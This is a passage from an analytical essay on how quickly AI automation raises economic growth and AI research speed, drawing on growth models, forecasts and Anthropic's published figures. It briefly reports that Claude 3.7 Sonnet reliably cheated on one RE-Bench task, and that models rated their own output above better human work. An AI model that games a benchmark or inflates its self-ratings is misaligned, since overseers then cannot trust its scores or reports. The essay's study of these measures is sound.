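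*Y* = (*Y₁*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + *Y₂*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + …)^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

Here *σ* describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. If output of every task except one were unlimited, total output would still only equal the output of that one task.

If *σ* is 0.5, a value chosen for convenience, the formula becomes *Y* = 1 / (1/*Y₁* + 1/*Y₂* + …). With ten equal tasks, making the output of eight of them ten times as large raises the total 3.6-fold, and making their output infinite raises it fivefold, the same figures as for the 100-hour project. Workers freed from the automated tasks can move to the other two, which would raise the total further.

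Choosing what to work on could be one of the weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much past growth came from automation. Machines improve faster than workers do, so productivity at a task grows faster once machines take it over. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. When the set of automated tasks is fixed, the weak links soon limit the gains from better machines. On this account, a model that improves from very good to superhuman at writing code adds less than one that becomes adequate at something people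 still do.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future produce very different results depending on how fast automation spreads. If it follows the pattern of American business as a whole, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy behaves like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. This happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links. The estimates are shaky because Jones and Tonetti had to ask ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they describe as heroic.

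Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of this sensible but expects automation sooner. In the fastest of the paper's scenarios that it discusses, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, while the post predicts at least 30%. Most of that disagreement is about when the remaining tasks will be automated, since both accept that unautomated tasks hold back growth.

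Quality can be a bottleneck as well as quantity. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so a bad result on one task spoils the rest. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a job has five tasks and a worker does each at 90% of the ideal quality, the quality of the whole job is 59% of the ideal. If a machine takes over one task at 60% quality, the result falls to 39%. The worker now has more time for the other four tasks, but would have to do each at 99.6% to get back to 59%.

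In such a job, an employer may ignore AI for years while its quality rises steadily, and then automate several tasks at once. Many published indices of jobs exposed to AI add up the risk to each task separately. Gans and Goldfarb point out that this overstates how many workers will lose their jobs. Automating part of a job can even raise workers' pay, because the tasks they keep become more valuable.

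The two economic models give good reasons to expect partial automation to disappoint, but they don't show how long automation will remain partial. If AI learns the remaining tasks within a few years, automating the last of them will be unusually valuable, because those tasks were the weak links that delayed growth.

### When passing work becomes cheap

People normally do their most valuable work first, so when AI makes work cheaper, the extra output tends to be worth less per piece. Suppose a company's best possible feature is worth 1, the second best ½, the third ⅓, and so on. If it can afford to build ten, they are worth about 2.9 in total. If AI lets it build a hundred, they are worth about 5.2. Ten times as many features pass their tests, but they are worth only 1.8 times as much. This assumes that the company can rank its ideas correctly, which Microsoft's experiments suggest is rare.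 If it ranks them poorly, some of the later features may be among the best, but the company would still have to find out which ones they are.

In 2025, Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code at AI companies, engineers' productivity would less than double, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code.

Some cheap work is very useful, though. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic counts this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. But they could still have been worth far more than it cost to have Claude make them.

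Forecasters who multiply the number of extra results by the hours a person would have needed for each will overestimate the gain. They would get a better estimate by working out how much sooner people finish the work they would have done anyway, then adding what the new work is worth to its users. The overestimate is largest for growth forecasts, because growth depends on the value of output. It doesn't affect a forecast that AI will solve a class of tasks.

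### Forecasts that already include a gap

Some forecasters have tried to include the gap from the start. As part of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when an AI company will develop a *superhuman coder*. They define this as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget.

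Their "benchmarks and gaps" method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a program can score. They used five of its seven tasks, dropping one because a model could do well by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They then projected when AI would reach about the level of the best human on RE-Bench, and estimated how much more progress AI would need from there to do real work. The table gives the median estimates in months, assuming AI keeps improving at its 2024 rate. Two forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave their own numbers.

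| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing month-long projects, with tests supplied | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Doing the exact projects AI companies do | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
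| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The forecasters expected AI to speed up its own development, which would shorten these times.

The third row comes closest to the gap between passing tests and doing what someone wanted. Lifland estimates six months, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 45 months. He and Jurkovic based their estimates on how much worse models do on RE-Bench when they can't make several attempts and keep the one with the best score. That drop measures how much a model relies on a score, but a model could do well without one and still misunderstand a vague description.

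The definition of a superhuman coder also leaves out coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first such system would have at least the research taste of a typical researcher at a leading company. Their forecast accounts for much of the difficulty of real engineering, but it adds no time for the system to learn to choose problems.

Adding the gaps made little difference to the dates. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2027 when he extended METR's time horizons and 2028 when he used benchmarks and gaps. A month later, he changed some assumptions after feedback, which moved both medians by two years, to 2029 and 2030, twice the difference between the methods. Jurkovic's median was 2027 with either method, while FutureSearch's, with benchmarks and gaps, was 2032.

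One reason is that Lifland's simpler method also included a gap. He thought a superhuman coder would need to handle six-month projects in real work, and that this corresponded to a horizon of about ten years on METR's tidier tasks. That factor of 20 would add about 19 months at the 4.5-month doubling time in his forecast.

The economist Daron Acemoglu allowed for a similar gap in his 2024 productivity forecast, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He first estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. He then argued that the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, while in harder tasks the right decision depends heavily on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for the harder tasks lowered his estimate to less than 0.53%, a reduction of about a fifth.

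Acemoglu's discount was small compared with the disagreement about the rest of his forecast. Jones and Tonetti summarise that forecast as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, and report that Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of his data, calculated 0.7. Acemoglu was right to treat tasks without a clear measure of success as harder. But a fixed discount can't show how soon AI will learn such tasks, and revising only the discount would still have given a very low forecast.

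### Anthropic's code and Anthropic's research

Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of these ideas at one company. In a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026, the company said Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But Anthropic estimated that Claude led only 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

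The 90% figure counts code as written by Claude whether an engineer described every function in detail or only named a goal. The 45-fold increase is in the volume of code, which also grows if Claude writes longer code than a person would or builds tools that nobody urgently needs. When Anthropic reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter, it said the figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

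The 26% is closer to what a forecaster of automated research needs, because it concerns who directs the work. Anthropic proposed this measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. The ratings use a scale that Epoch AI developed (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). AI also collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work, but didn't operate fully autonomously in any of it.

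None of these figures measures how much faster Anthropic improves its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's November assessment, which drew on eleven weeks at the company, found that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models in the analysis lowers it to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI.

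The amount of code per engineer grew more than 45-fold, but progress roughly doubled. Part of the difference comes from limited computing power, since faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. The rest presumably comes from the work that people still do and from code that adds little.

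Even the doubling may overstate progress on valuable work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, progress on messier work has sped up less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check this.

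The rapid rise to 26% is still evidence against a fixed ceiling. In March, Claude led 1% of the work. If people always had to lead the other 99%, then by Amdahl's law AI could never make the research more than about 1% faster, even if Claude did its part instantly. The same calculation in August gives a ceiling of 35%. METR's estimate is already above that, because AI also speeds up work that people lead. A forecaster who treated the human share in either month as permanent would have been wrong within half a year.

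However, the rise could come from AI doing extra work rather than taking over work from people. If people led 99 projects in March and Claude led one, and in August people still led 99 but Claude led 35, Claude's share would rise from 1% to 26% without anyone having less to do. To show which happened, Anthropic would have to publish how many hours people spend on each finished piece of research. Claude's own ratings might also be too generous, since models in Epoch's tests preferred their own output to better work by people.

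Even if people really are handing over work, they may hand over the easy parts first. *When AI builds itself* says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. If Claude took over all of the research work except 20% that needed such judgement, research could become at most five times as fast until Claude learned to do that part too. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so if such a ceiling exists, Anthropic probably hasn't reached it yet.
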